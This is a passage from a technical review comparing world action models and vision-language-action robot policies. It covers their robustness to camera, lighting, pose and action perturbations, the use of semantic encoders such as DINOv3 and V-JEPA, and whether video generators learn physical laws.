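The type of perturbation matters more than these averages show. LingBot-VA kept most of its success under new light, image noise and cluttered layouts, where π0.5 did much worse. For example, when Zhang and colleagues changed the light in a coloured-block ranking task, π0.5 misjudged its grasp of the red block and didn't recover, while LingBot-VA finished the task. Cosmos Policy and GE-Act also did well under noise and new light on LIBERO-Plus, but π0.5 did about as well there.

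Small changes to the camera did far more damage. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, the head camera was moved up to 15% closer and turned by up to 5 degrees about each axis, while the two wrist cameras stayed as they were. This cut LingBot-VA's success rate from 92.1% to 28.9%. π0.5 did better, at 45.6%.

New starting poses reduced LingBot-VA's success rate to 36.2%. These poses shifted the robot's joint angles by up to 13 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 6, and in a quarter of trials each gripper also started almost fully open or almost closed. But Motus lost only 2 points under the same changes, and X-VLA lost less than one. So models built on video generators are not always sensitive to the starting pose, and neither are VLAs.

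The way a model expresses its actions may partly explain how well it copes with new poses. According to Zhang and colleagues' list of model designs, the three that coped best with new poses on LIBERO-Plus (X-VLA, π0.5 and GE-Act) all predict absolute gripper positions, whereas Cosmos Policy predicts changes from the current position. A command to move to an absolute position can bring the arm back to its usual path from any starting point. This can't be the whole explanation, because LingBot-VA also predicts absolute positions and isn't among the top three.

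Zhang and colleagues offer the broader explanation that video pretraining helps little when the geometry of the scene changes. They found that Cosmos Policy's predicted images stayed accurate under noise and new lighting, and the model even removed the noise from the moving arm. But with some unusual backgrounds, the predictions had distorted shapes and inconsistent colours.

WAMs also take longer to choose their actions. On the same hardware, π0.5 took 63 milliseconds to produce a chunk of 50 actions, while GE-Act took 300 milliseconds for 36 actions and Cosmos Policy took 390 for 16. LingBot-VA took 5.2 seconds for 32 actions in its RoboTwin setting, which uses 25 denoising steps for the video and 50 for the actions. A simulator can pause for that long, but a real scene may change before the next chunk is ready. LingBot-VA's setting for real robots takes 480 milliseconds, with three denoising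 steps for the video and five for the actions. Its robustness results come from the slower setting, so they don't show how robust the faster one is.

### What else differed between the models

A fair test of whether prediction helps would compare two policies that differ only in whether they learn to predict the future. Zhang and colleagues mostly compared finished models, which also differ in many other ways.

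Training data is the most important difference. π0.5 trained on RoboTwin's full set of 27,500 demonstrations, and *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports that LingBot-VA and Motus did too. Of these demonstrations, 25,000 come from randomized scenes, so all three models had some exposure to changes in light, background and layout, but none to new camera positions or starting poses. LingBot-VA generally does well on the changes it had seen in training and poorly on those it had not.

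Familiarity with the randomized scenes can't fully explain the results, because π0.5 was trained on the same scenes and its success rate still fell to 49.6% under new lighting. Image noise is a better test of what video pretraining contributes, since RoboTwin's randomization doesn't include it. The evidence from that test is mixed. LingBot-VA had a success rate of 80.9%, while Motus, which also has a video generator, had a success rate of 43.1%.

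The models also differ in their pretraining. *Fast-WAM* (2026) reports that LingBot-VA succeeds 92.2% of the time on the ordinary RoboTwin benchmark with pretraining on robot recordings and 80.6% without it, while Motus succeeds 87.8% and 77.3% of the time. Without that pretraining, LingBot-VA's lead over π0.5, which scores 78.4%, shrinks from almost 14 points to about 2. π0.5 had its own robot pretraining, so this comparison doesn't settle which design is better, but internet video alone can't explain LingBot-VA's lead.

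The same model can also get very different scores depending on who tests it. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, scored 53.6% on LIBERO-Plus when Fei and colleagues tested it and 69.4% when Zhang and colleagues reran it in JAX, the software framework of its original implementation. That 15.8-point difference is as large as the gap between LingBot-VA and π0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. Under camera changes, π0's success rate rose from 13.8% to 61.0%. Zhang and colleagues took the LIBERO-Plus scores of five other VLAs from Fei and colleagues and those of two more from the papers that introduced them, and any of these scores might change on a rerun.

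The loss also depends on which cameras a model uses. Fei and colleagues tested two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA, one with a wrist camera and one without. Under changes to the main camera, the version with the wrist camera succeeded in 56.4% of trials and the other in 10.4%. These changes don't affect the wrist camera, so a robot that has one keeps a familiar close-up view. WorldVLA, which is trained partly on world modelling, scored only 25.0% overall on LIBERO-Plus and 0.1% under camera changes, but it uses only the main camera, so we can't infer much about world modelling from its scores.

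High scores on reworded instructions can also mislead, because a policy that ignores its instructions is unaffected by rewording. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO's Object suite after Fei and colleagues deleted the instructions. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success fell almost to zero, and it often made the movements for the original task.

Neither comparison includes DreamZero, the WAM whose designers make the clearest case for learning from video. Zhang and colleagues left it out because its released version would need retraining for these robots, which would be too expensive, and because the model takes more than 15 minutes to warm up.

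### Why WAM scores on LIBERO-Plus range from 50% to 88%

Later studies trained many more WAMs on the standard LIBERO demonstrations and tested them on LIBERO-Plus. Their results vary so much that it is hard to generalize about how robust WAMs are.

Fast-WAM, a latent WAM with no robot pretraining, succeeds in 97.6% of trials on standard LIBERO. On LIBERO-Plus, *CoT-WAM* (2026) lists it at 51.5%, *BFA-WAM* (2026) at 49.5% and *SVA-WAM* (2026) at 53.8%. *ChangeWAM* (2026) reports 49.7% over all 10,030 cases. Fast-WAM's success rate therefore falls by close to half, and it loses about three times as many percentage points as Cosmos Policy.

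Fast-WAM also lacks the strengths that Zhang and colleagues found in other WAMs. *SVA-WAM* reports that Fast-WAM scores 77.5% under new light but only 46.7% under image noise, where Cosmos Policy reaches 92.7%. Under camera changes, Fast-WAM's score falls to 21.0%.

Other WAMs without robot pretraining do far better than Fast-WAM, so its lack of robot pretraining doesn't seem to explain this. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) lists each model's hours of robot pretraining next to its score and introduces a new WAM, E2EWAM. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the highest score here for a WAM without large-scale robot pretraining.

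| Model | Type | Robot pretraining | LIBERO-Plus, % | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | WAM | None | 49.5–53.8 | *BFA-WAM*, *SVA-WAM* |
| π0-FAST | VLA | Over 10,000 hours | 61.6 | *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* |
| LingBot-VA | WAM | 16,000 hours | 69.5 | *CoT-WAM* |
| Faster-WAM | WAM | None | 73.6–78.3 | *BFA-WAM*, *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* |
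| BFA-WAM | WAM | None | 81.1 | *BFA-WAM* |
| E2EWAM | WAM | 6,383 hours | 84.5 | *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* |
| ΔWAM | WAM | No large-scale pretraining | 87.8 | *ΔWAM* |
| Qwen-Robot Manip Context | VLA | 38,100 hours | 91.4 | *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* |

WAMs with no robot pretraining appear near both the bottom and the top, as do VLAs with a great deal of it. Details of design and training evidently make a large difference within each group. *ChangeWAM*, for example, raises Fast-WAM's score from 49.7% to 79.0% by adding its own training mechanisms. In 4D-WAM, another WAM, a better initialization alone raises the score from 69.0% to 80.4%. Whether the model generates a future at run time also appears to make a large difference. In a matched comparison in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*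 (2026), an explicit WAM scores 67.7% and a latent one 53.8%.

Chance in the individual trials explains little of this spread. With 10,030 cases, a score of 80% has a margin of error of less than one point, but the two scores for Faster-WAM are almost five points apart. That gap suggests the researchers trained or ran the model differently. *RoboSeed* (2026) ran each LIBERO-Plus variant only once, so, as the paper notes, its results can't show whether a robot that succeeded on a variant would succeed again.

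Some scores also measure slightly different things. ΔWAM's 87.8% pools all the cases, whereas *ChangeWAM* averages the four LIBERO suites equally. *OA-WAM* (2026) reports 91.1% for its model, averaged equally over the seven perturbations. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* excludes the UniWAM model because its developers had fine-tuned the tested version on LIBERO-Plus.

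Training on the perturbations raises success rates, but by different amounts for different perturbations. When Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on their perturbed demonstrations, its success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% from new starting poses. With such training, the overall success of the WAM in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) rose from 80.2% to 91.8%, and new starting poses remained its weakest category at 71.0%. Policies seem able to learn to handle a wider range of camera views from more data of the same kind. Starting poses are harder, perhaps because the policy has to produce a new movement as well as recognize a new picture.

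Camera changes remain difficult for models without such training. ΔWAM's total is 2.1 points higher than π0.5's, but it succeeds in only 60.9% of trials under camera changes, 14.9 points below the best competitor.

A model can have a high total score and still lack some basic abilities. LIBERO-Pro, another set of altered LIBERO tasks, includes a test that rearranges the objects. *CogACT2* (2026) reports that Cosmos Policy succeeds in 0.9% of those trials, 4D-WAM in 3.1% and Fast-WAM in 0.2%. Given its 0.9% here, Cosmos Policy's 82.2% on the LIBERO-Plus layout test is less reassuring. Part of that test only adds irrelevant objects. Fei and colleagues found that several VLAs coped well with added objects but did much worse when the target itself moved, and concluded that the models had memorized where the target usually stands.

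Perturbations can also compound each other's effects. Fei and colleagues applied them to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 trials per combination, and found that success was consistently lower than it would have been if the two effects were independent. A robot in a new room may well face a new camera angle, new light and new clutter together, so testing one change at a time probably underestimates how much success it would lose.

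### Errors in the actions themselves

Neither LIBERO-Plus nor RoboTwin 2.0-Plus disturbs the robot's commands on their way to the motors. This is a serious omission, according to *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The study tested VLAs on LIBERO under 17 perturbations, five of which altered the actions. One added a constant bias to every command, for example, while others added random noise or sudden spikes.

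Without any perturbation, π0 succeeded in 96.0% of trials. Averaged by type, its success rates were:

| What Guo and colleagues perturbed | Average success, % | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 44.5 | Constant bias, 23.0 |
| Camera images | 62.6 | Dead pixels, 20.8 |
| Surroundings | 74.8 | External force, 37.1 |
| Instructions | 80.9 | Reworded vocabulary, 78.7 |

Success was lowest on average when the actions were changed, although dead pixels did more damage than any single action change. Changes to the surroundings would look almost harmless without the external force, which Guo and colleagues also count as a disturbance to the robot's output. π0's success rate stayed above 93% with new lighting and with irrelevant objects.

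Adding noise to π0's actions equal to 2.5% of the maximum allowed value cut its success to 52.4%, and at 5% it failed completely. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the policy's training on a fixed set of demonstrations. One wrong movement can take the arm to a position that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes become more likely.

The comparison between categories depends on how strong each perturbation is. Guo and colleagues express strength as a percentage of the maximum value in each category, but 5% of an arm's movement need not be as hard to handle as 5% of a pixel's brightness. The results show that these policies are very sensitive to small action errors, but they are less conclusive evidence that actions are the policies' weakest point. The study includes no WAMs, so it can't show whether learning to predict the effects of actions would help.

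BYOVLA, which finds and replaces distracting parts of the image, improved π0's average success under visual corruption by 4.0 points but brought no measurable gain in the non-visual categories. Guo and colleagues' own method trains the policy on the most harmful small errors it can find in inputs and actions. It raised success by an average of 17.2 points for perturbed inputs, but by only 8.0 points for perturbed actions and external forces.

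## Why do predicted futures drift back to the training scenes, and do semantic features cure it?

With an explicit WAM, people can compare the predicted video with the scene in front of the robot. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ST-WAM* for LingBot-VA and for Fast-WAM-Joint, a variant of Fast-WAM that generates video and actions together. Both models had learned from LIBERO's demonstrations and had never seen the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. For each model, the researchers randomly chose 30 cases each with a new background, new light and a new camera position, then inspected all 180 predicted videos by hand. In 70.6% of them, the video clearly drifted away from the actual scene and towards the look of the training scenes. They call this **training-distribution hallucination**. In the mug scene, the arm would face a blue table, but the predicted video would show the brown one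 from the recordings.

The audit shows that drift is common but doesn't measure how often it makes the robot fail. It also pools shifts of very different difficulty. On the full LIBERO-Plus, Fast-WAM-Joint succeeds in 90.0% of trials under new lighting, 44.9% with new backgrounds and 34.0% with a moved camera.

### How a blue table turns brown

Denoising may explain why predicted futures drift back to the training scenes. Where noise hides the clean clip, the output with the smallest average squared error is an average of all the clean clips that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by probability. Those probabilities come from the training data.

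Suppose that one number describes the colour of the table, from 0 for brown to 1 for blue. The tables in the training scenes are all close to brown, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of *s*. The noise has a standard deviation of σ. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true colour, given a noisy value *y*, is

D(y) = s² / (s² + σ²) × y

With s = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.1. A reading of 1, the average for a blue table, therefore becomes 0.1, which is nearly brown. The network learned this correction because almost every blue reading in the training data came from a brown table plus noise. If the training tables had varied more, with s = 0.9, the multiplier would be 0.9 and the table would stay blue.

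A real video generator also receives the current frame without noise, so it could copy the colour from there. Pretraining on varied video rewards copying, since the colour differs from clip to clip, but fine-tuning in one room doesn't. If the table is brown in all fifty recordings, a network that has memorised "brown" makes the same predictions as one that copies the colour, so both have the same training loss.

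The difference appears only when the robot faces a blue table. The latents of the future frames start as pure noise, which contains no blue, so the model can fill them with the brown table from training. Later denoising steps then start from a partly brown table and make it browner. The network's internal features may also shift towards the training scene, which would affect control because the action predictions depend on those features.

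Errors can arise before the model predicts anything. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and describe how its encoder and decoder can replace an unfamiliar scene with the nearest familiar one. Given a new maze, the model might redraw the agent and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a training maze. The forward model then predicts movement through the wrong maze. Robot WAMs usually reuse an encoder trained on much more varied video, so this error is a less likely reason for a table to change colour.

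Hansen and Wang found that hallucination was concentrated in situations the training data rarely covered, and they attribute it mainly to those gaps. In the toy calculation, too, training on a wider range of tables is enough to keep the blue table blue in the predictions.

### Why a reconstruction code mixes appearance with task state

The drift would matter less if the code kept the positions of the gripper and the mug separate from the look of the room. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested for this separation on 290 triplets of frames. Two frames in each triplet show the start of the same task, with the robot and objects in identical positions but under different visual conditions. The third shows the end of the task in an ordinary LIBERO demonstration.

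They compared DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, with the VAE of Wan 2.2, the video generator on which Fast-WAM is built. The cosine similarity between the codes for the ordinary and altered starting frames, which is 1 when the codes point in the same direction, averaged 0.904 for DINOv3 and 0.686 for the VAE. The altered starting frame was closer to the ordinary starting frame, which shows the same state, than to the ordinary final frame in 95.2% of triplets for DINOv3 and 60.0% for the VAE.

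The ranking is the better evidence because, with some codes, even unrelated pictures have high similarity. A random guess would be right half the time, so the VAE's 60.0% is poor. In four out of ten triplets, the change in appearance outweighed the difference between an unstarted task and a finished one.

This happens because the VAE learns to redraw the whole picture, and the table fills much more of it than the mug. A new tablecloth therefore changes numbers throughout the code, while moving the mug changes only the numbers for two small areas, where it was and where it is now. DINO models learn to give matching features to differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture, so a new colour changes their features less.

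However, the start and end of a task are easy to tell apart, so the triplets don't show whether DINOv3 can distinguish a gripper touching the handle from one a centimetre short of it.

### Adding semantic features to the prediction

ST-WAM, by Wang, Hu and colleagues, is a latent WAM like Fast-WAM. It adds a second description of the scene that changes less with appearance, rather than trying to stop the videos from drifting. In training, it predicts both future VAE latents and future DINOv3 features. It also keeps the DINOv3 features of four earlier frames and uses the current image and instruction to pick out what is relevant in them.

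On LIBERO-Plus, ST-WAM succeeds in 72.8% of trials, 21.3 percentage points more than Fast-WAM. Tests on a real arm covered five tasks, including hanging a mug on a rack, after both models had trained on 50 demonstrations per task under fixed conditions. When the tabletop, lighting or object colours changed, alone or together, success fell from 64.7% to an average of 25.8% for Fast-WAM and from 79.3% to 61.5% for ST-WAM. With all three changes at once, ST-WAM succeeded in only 48.0% of trials and Fast-WAM in 15.3%.

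Semantic features did not work as a replacement for the VAE. When the model predicted only DINOv3 features and had no history, it scored 39.7% on LIBERO-Plus, below Fast-WAM's 51.5%. Predicting both DINOv3 features and VAE latents raised the score to 66.4%, and adding history raised it to 72.8%. Feeding the current DINOv3 features into the network without training it to predict future ones brought no gain.

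Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CSWAM*, use V-JEPA 2.1 for the same purpose. Their model extends Fast-WAM with a network that reads V-JEPA features from eight recent frames and learns to predict the next ones. Because V-JEPA encodes the frames together, its features can represent motion as well as objects. The researchers trained on RoboTwin's clean scenes only and then tested on randomized ones. These are the success rates in per cent:

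| Model | Robot pretraining | Clean scenes | Randomized scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | None | 63.68 | 1.82 |
| Fast-WAM | 5,000 hours | 76.68 | 10.16 |
| CSWAM | None | 78.48 | 9.36 |
| CSWAM | 5,000 hours | 84.46 | 45.18 |

The main gain, from 10.16% to 45.18%, depends on the pretraining. In randomized scenes, semantic features and pretraining each add about 8 points to the weakest model when used alone, but together they add 43, possibly because a stable description of the scene helps little until the model has seen enough robot data to connect it to good movements. Even the best version scores 39 points lower when the scenes change.

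In Liu and colleagues' tests on a real two-armed robot, CSWAM succeeded in 70.0% of trials under shifted conditions and Fast-WAM in 27.5%. In the hardest setting, with a new room, light, tabletop, objects and containers, CSWAM sorted toys in 75% of trials but folded a towel in only two of twenty (10%).

Wider data also helps in other designs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *V-JEPA Policy*, a WAM that uses V-JEPA 2.1 features and no pretrained video generator. Trained on LIBERO alone, it scored 79.25% on LIBERO-Plus. Pretraining its future-feature predictor on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings from varied real settings, raised the score to 91.50%, even though they used only the videos and instructions, not the actions. Much longer training on the LIBERO demonstrations reached only 81.64%, so the gain came from the new data and not just from more training. These results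 support Hansen and Wang's emphasis on data coverage, even for a model that already uses semantic features.

### Which code works best

The comparisons so far also differ in model design. *PreWAM* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) held the design fixed and changed only what the policy learned to predict: DINOv3 features, VAE latents or V-JEPA 2 features. The policy has a vision-language backbone, and the prediction serves only as a training signal. On standard LIBERO, the three versions scored within 0.20 points of each other. The gaps were larger on LIBERO-Plus, where the DINOv3 version did best overall and clearly beat the VAE version when the camera, background or lighting changed. The VAE version did best with new starting poses and reworded instructions, and nearly matched the DINOv3 version under image noise.

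The finished PreWAM predicts how DINOv3 features change over short, medium and long intervals. It scores 79.1% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 72.7% without future prediction and 65.9% without pretraining on robot and human videos. Again, broader data contributed more than the choice of prediction target. On LIBERO-Pro, PreWAM averages 58.7%.

Other matched comparisons rank the codes differently. *The Right Future for Action* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a compact summary of Fast-WAM's features to predict a chosen encoder's output for future frames. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) adds 13 encoders, one at a time, to a WAM that keeps its VAE.

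| Comparison | How the model uses the code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | As the only prediction target | DINOv3 ahead of the VAE and V-JEPA 2 on LIBERO-Plus |
| *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* | Alongside the VAE | LIBERO-Plus: DINOv3 84.0%, V-JEPA 2.1 82.4%, VAE alone 74.7% |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | Instead of the VAE, with no pretrained generator | LIBERO-Plus: V-JEPA 2.1 79.3%, DINOv3 64.3%, VAE 46.4% |
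| Gu and colleagues | As a training target for a compact summary | LIBERO-Plus: V-JEPA 2 87.3%, DINOv2 52.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Alongside the VAE, with recent frames | RoboTwin after training on both kinds of scene: V-JEPA 2.1 94.3%, DINOv3 92.8% on randomized scenes |

No single encoder is best, and how a model uses the code can matter more than the code itself. The semantic encoders perform similarly when the model keeps the VAE, but their results differ much more when one code has to supply all the information.

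The VAE also does worse in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' comparison than in ST-WAM, where it beat DINOv3 as the only prediction target. This is probably because ST-WAM used a video generator already pretrained on the VAE's latent code. Much of the VAE's value to a WAM may therefore come from that generator.

To explain their own large gap, Gu and colleagues rendered the same simulated state with different lighting and table textures and measured how much the model's summary changed. It changed least in the version that learned from V-JEPA 2, which also had the largest gain in success over Fast-WAM under those changes. They note that this is an association across a few models, so it does not prove that stability caused the gain.

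### Which shifts improve

If semantic features worked mainly by filtering out appearance, they should help more with changes in lighting and background than with changes in camera position and starting pose. The table gives LIBERO-Plus success rates in per cent. The last two columns come from *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* and differ only in whether DINOv3 features were added.

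| Condition | Fast-WAM | ST-WAM | CSWAM | PreWAM | VAE alone | VAE + DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 78.2 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 97.4 | 94.3 | 98.5 |
| Background | 53.7 | 74.2 | 91.8 | 93.9 | 62.0 | 83.9 |
| Noise | 37.7 | 79.5 | 72.6 | 62.7 | 66.6 | 86.0 |
| Camera | 16.4 | 55.4 | 85.9 | 54.6 | 51.2 | 64.2 |
| Starting pose | 44.5 | 60.1 | 52.1 | 73.0 | 77.8 | 82.5 |
| Layout | 60.7 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
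| Language | 68.9 | 79.3 | 80.2 | 89.3 | 91.1 | 93.8 |
| Total | 51.5 | 72.8 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 74.7 | 84.0 |

Because the starting rates differ, the share of failures removed is a more useful comparison. In the matched pair on the right, DINOv3 removes 74% of the failures under new lighting and 58% of those from new backgrounds and from noise. It removes only 27% of the failures from camera changes, 21% from starting poses and 7% from layout.

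CSWAM, however, removes 83% of Fast-WAM's failures under camera changes, though only 14% of those from new starting poses. Features that identify the mug from a new angle can be enough when the camera moves, but they don't supply the new movement that a new starting pose requires. The comparison is not quite clean, because Liu and colleagues describe CSWAM as starting from robot-pretrained weights, while their results table lists it as having no robot pretraining.

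Success on the starting-pose trials can improve too. V-JEPA Policy succeeds in 80.7% of them without pretraining and 93.0% when its predictor is pretrained on DROID. The same design without that pretraining reaches 63.4% with DINOv3 features and 57.3% with VAE features. Features learned from video seem to help here, but they are not sufficient, since CSWAM also uses V-JEPA 2.1 and Gu and colleagues' V-JEPA 2 version reaches only 62.8%.

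Semantic features don't reliably help with camera changes either. In Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' comparison, DINOv3 scores 82.8% with new textures and the VAE scores 10.1%, but under camera changes DINOv3 scores 28.5% and the VAE 35.8%. Chi and colleagues found the opposite order for camera changes. Adding an encoder that learned to reconstruct scenes in 3D doesn't solve the problem either. In *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?*, one such encoder, VGGT-Ω, does slightly worse than DINOv3 on both camera changes and starting poses.

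### What a code that ignores appearance can lose

An encoder becomes insensitive to appearance by giving similar codes to images that differ in ways its training treated as unimportant. A small shift or rotation is unimportant for recognizing a mug, but it can determine whether the fingers grasp the handle or miss it.

Coarse resolution adds to the problem. ST-WAM's version of DINOv3 produces one set of features for each 16-by-16-pixel patch. If an image 224 pixels wide covers a metre of table, each patch spans about seven centimetres. The features can still record where the handle lies within the patch, but learning to recognize objects doesn't ensure that they record it precisely.

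*What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (Yeom, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a small network could recover a robot's actions from the features of different encoders. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average action. After fine-tuning on inverse dynamics, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.84, while two encoders trained on still images, Web-DINO and SigLIP 2, scored 0.16 and 0.17. The image encoders preserved some information about how far the gripper moved, but the network could not recover its rotation, and a robot needs both to line up its fingers with a handle.

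Reconstruction codes scored even lower, below zero, and also failed on rotation. A VAE may keep enough detail to redraw the handle without storing its angle in a form that a small network can use. The test also puts codes that represent position by where in the image a feature occurs at a disadvantage, because it first averages the features over the whole image.

These scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. They come from four of the 26 tasks that Yeom and colleagues held out. Without fine-tuning, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.449 on those four tasks but about zero when tested on all 26. The benefit of fine-tuning on correctly matched actions still held across all 26.

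V-JEPA has weaknesses of its own in close-up views. *DUET-DINO* (2026) finds that forward models built on DINOv3 features plan better than those built on V-JEPA 2 features. In images from the wrist camera, V-JEPA 2's features for a patch of the target object also matched unrelated parts of the scene, and its forward model underestimated how much the view would change. The wrist camera gives the closest view of contact, so such errors could matter most in the final approach to the mug.

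However, better recovery of actions doesn't guarantee better control. When Yeom and colleagues trained π0.5 to match features from several of these encoders, success on rearranged long tasks rose from 8% to as much as 24%. But averaged over all the shifts in LIBERO-Pro, the policies scored between 65.0% and 69.0%, compared with 68.7% for π0.5 without the extra training.

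## Do models trained on video learn physics that holds in new conditions?

A robot that recognizes a mug under any lamp still has to predict how the mug will move. A model trained on video may have learned what motion usually looks like, or it may have learned the law that produces the motion. Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict where Mars would be, but Newton's law of gravitation gives both those ellipses and the path of a cannonball. Both kinds of knowledge lead to the same predictions in familiar conditions, so researchers have to change the conditions or look inside the model to tell them apart.

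### From ellipses to forces

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small video generators from scratch on simulated clips of coloured balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell. Each generator received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and produced the rest. For a ball moving at constant speed, the average velocity error was 0.012 when the ball's speed and size stayed within the training range, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method gives on correct clips. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, and neither larger models nor a hundred times more data reliably reduced it.

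The models handled new combinations of familiar objects better. In a second simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as bars and jars, giving 70 possible combinations. When the training clips covered six combinations, people judged 67% of the generated videos of unseen combinations physically abnormal. With 60 combinations in training, the figure fell to 10%.

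The failures suggest that the generators were copying the most similar training clip. A generator trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes reversed the direction of a slow ball. One trained on red balls and blue squares turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares in all 1,400 tests. Like the blue table that turns brown, these objects drift back to the training data, but in motion and shape rather than color.

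Accurate prediction doesn't show that a model has learned the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance, and each of four other samples produced a different formula.

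Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of this failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated codes, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and tested how well a linear formula could recover physical quantities from its internal features. A score of 1 means perfect recovery:

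| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network calculated something close to Newton's force when given a short history, and fitted Kepler's ellipse when given a long one. The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing models by prediction error would therefore favour the network that had not learned Newton's force law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues expect the force-based network to generalize better to unfamiliar situations, but present this as speculation.

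### What current video generators get right

Large pretrained video generators can now learn a physical law that extends beyond their training clips, at least for one narrow system. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated objects hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Before fine-tuning, none of their six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. The team then fine-tuned the generators on 5,206 clips, and no term in the training objective rewarded correct physics. On 400 unseen cases, including pendulums shorter and longer than any in training, the best generator, Wan, had an average horizontal error of 19 millimetres, less than one pixel.

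Five of the six generators also learned that a pendulum takes longer per swing when it starts at a larger angle. The difference is 7.1% between starting angles of 10 and 60 degrees. The terms behind this effect account for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training clips, so the generators could have fit the clips almost as well without learning it.

Generators that could reproduce the correct motion did not always do so from a single frame. When Li, Wang and colleagues provided two seconds of earlier motion, all five of those generators continued the swing from 60 degrees correctly. From a single frame, only Wan did so, in three of four attempts, while Hunyuan left the object frozen in mid-air. The generators also reproduced sustained swinging more faithfully than brief impacts, which is a drawback for robotics because grasping and placing depend on contact.

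The timing of a pendulum depends on its length, which is visible, and on gravity, which was the same in every clip. General video models do much worse when the prompt specifies a property that isn't visible. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) gave ten of them an opening image and a prompt that stated the gravity, friction and initial speed. It then searched a physics simulator for the values that best reproduced the generated motion. This method has typical errors below 4% on correct videos. On the generated videos, the recovered gravity was almost unrelated to the prompted gravity, with rank correlations between −0.13 and +0.16, compared with +0.77 for correct videos. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest gravity error of the ten, but when the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 m/s², the motion in its video best fitted 11.8 m/s², which is more than Earth's gravity.

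Li, Zhang and colleagues also paired scenes in which one change reverses the outcome. For example, a sliding book tips a can onto a shelf only if the book moves fast enough. The best model got both outcomes right in 42% of the cases the researchers could score. By standard measures of image similarity, which miss such errors, repeating the opening frame beat every model. Fine-tuning on simulated clips with known gravity, friction and speed reduced the errors, even for types of interaction the clips left out.

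Other tests show similar gaps. In *Principia* (2026), a video model called Omni gave two pendulums of different lengths similar periods, though its sliding blocks looked plausible. *PhysicsMind* (2026) found that seven generators had almost no reliable control over an object's centre of mass. According to *Apple-π* (2026), video models handle a single law better than a chain of events where each starts from the result of the last, such as a mug tipping and then rolling.

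A video generator's internal features may contain more information about physics than its videos show. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran three generators backwards, from a finished clip to noise, and trained linear classifiers on their internal features. For Wan, the classifiers distinguished physically possible clips from impossible ones with 81% accuracy, compared with 71% for one version of V-JEPA 2. Classifiers trained on the VAE latents that Wan receives as input scored 50%, which is chance, so the information must arise during denoising. A WAM's action predictions also draw on internal features, so they could in principle use correct information about physics even when the video gets the physics wrong. But Esmati, Nath and colleagues caution that recovering such information doesn't prove that the model represents a physical law.

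Robots also need predictions that respond correctly to their actions. *ACWM-Phys* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate action-conditioned video model in each of eight simulated settings, then tested the models after changing the number, size or arrangement of the objects, or the region in which the robot worked. Error in the moving parts of the image quadrupled for an arm that reached outside its usual region and rose by almost half for cloth of a new size, but it didn't rise when the number of cubes changed. With new water levels, some of the water disappeared from the predicted video as the robot poured it. Only the VAE was pretrained, so these results don't measure what a pretrained video generator would add. Most of the changes were also visible, unlike a change in mass or friction.

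### Why one image can't reveal friction

Suppose that the gripper pushes a block across the table and releases it at 1 m/s. The block stops when friction has used up its kinetic energy:

½mv² = μmgd, so d = v² / (2μg)

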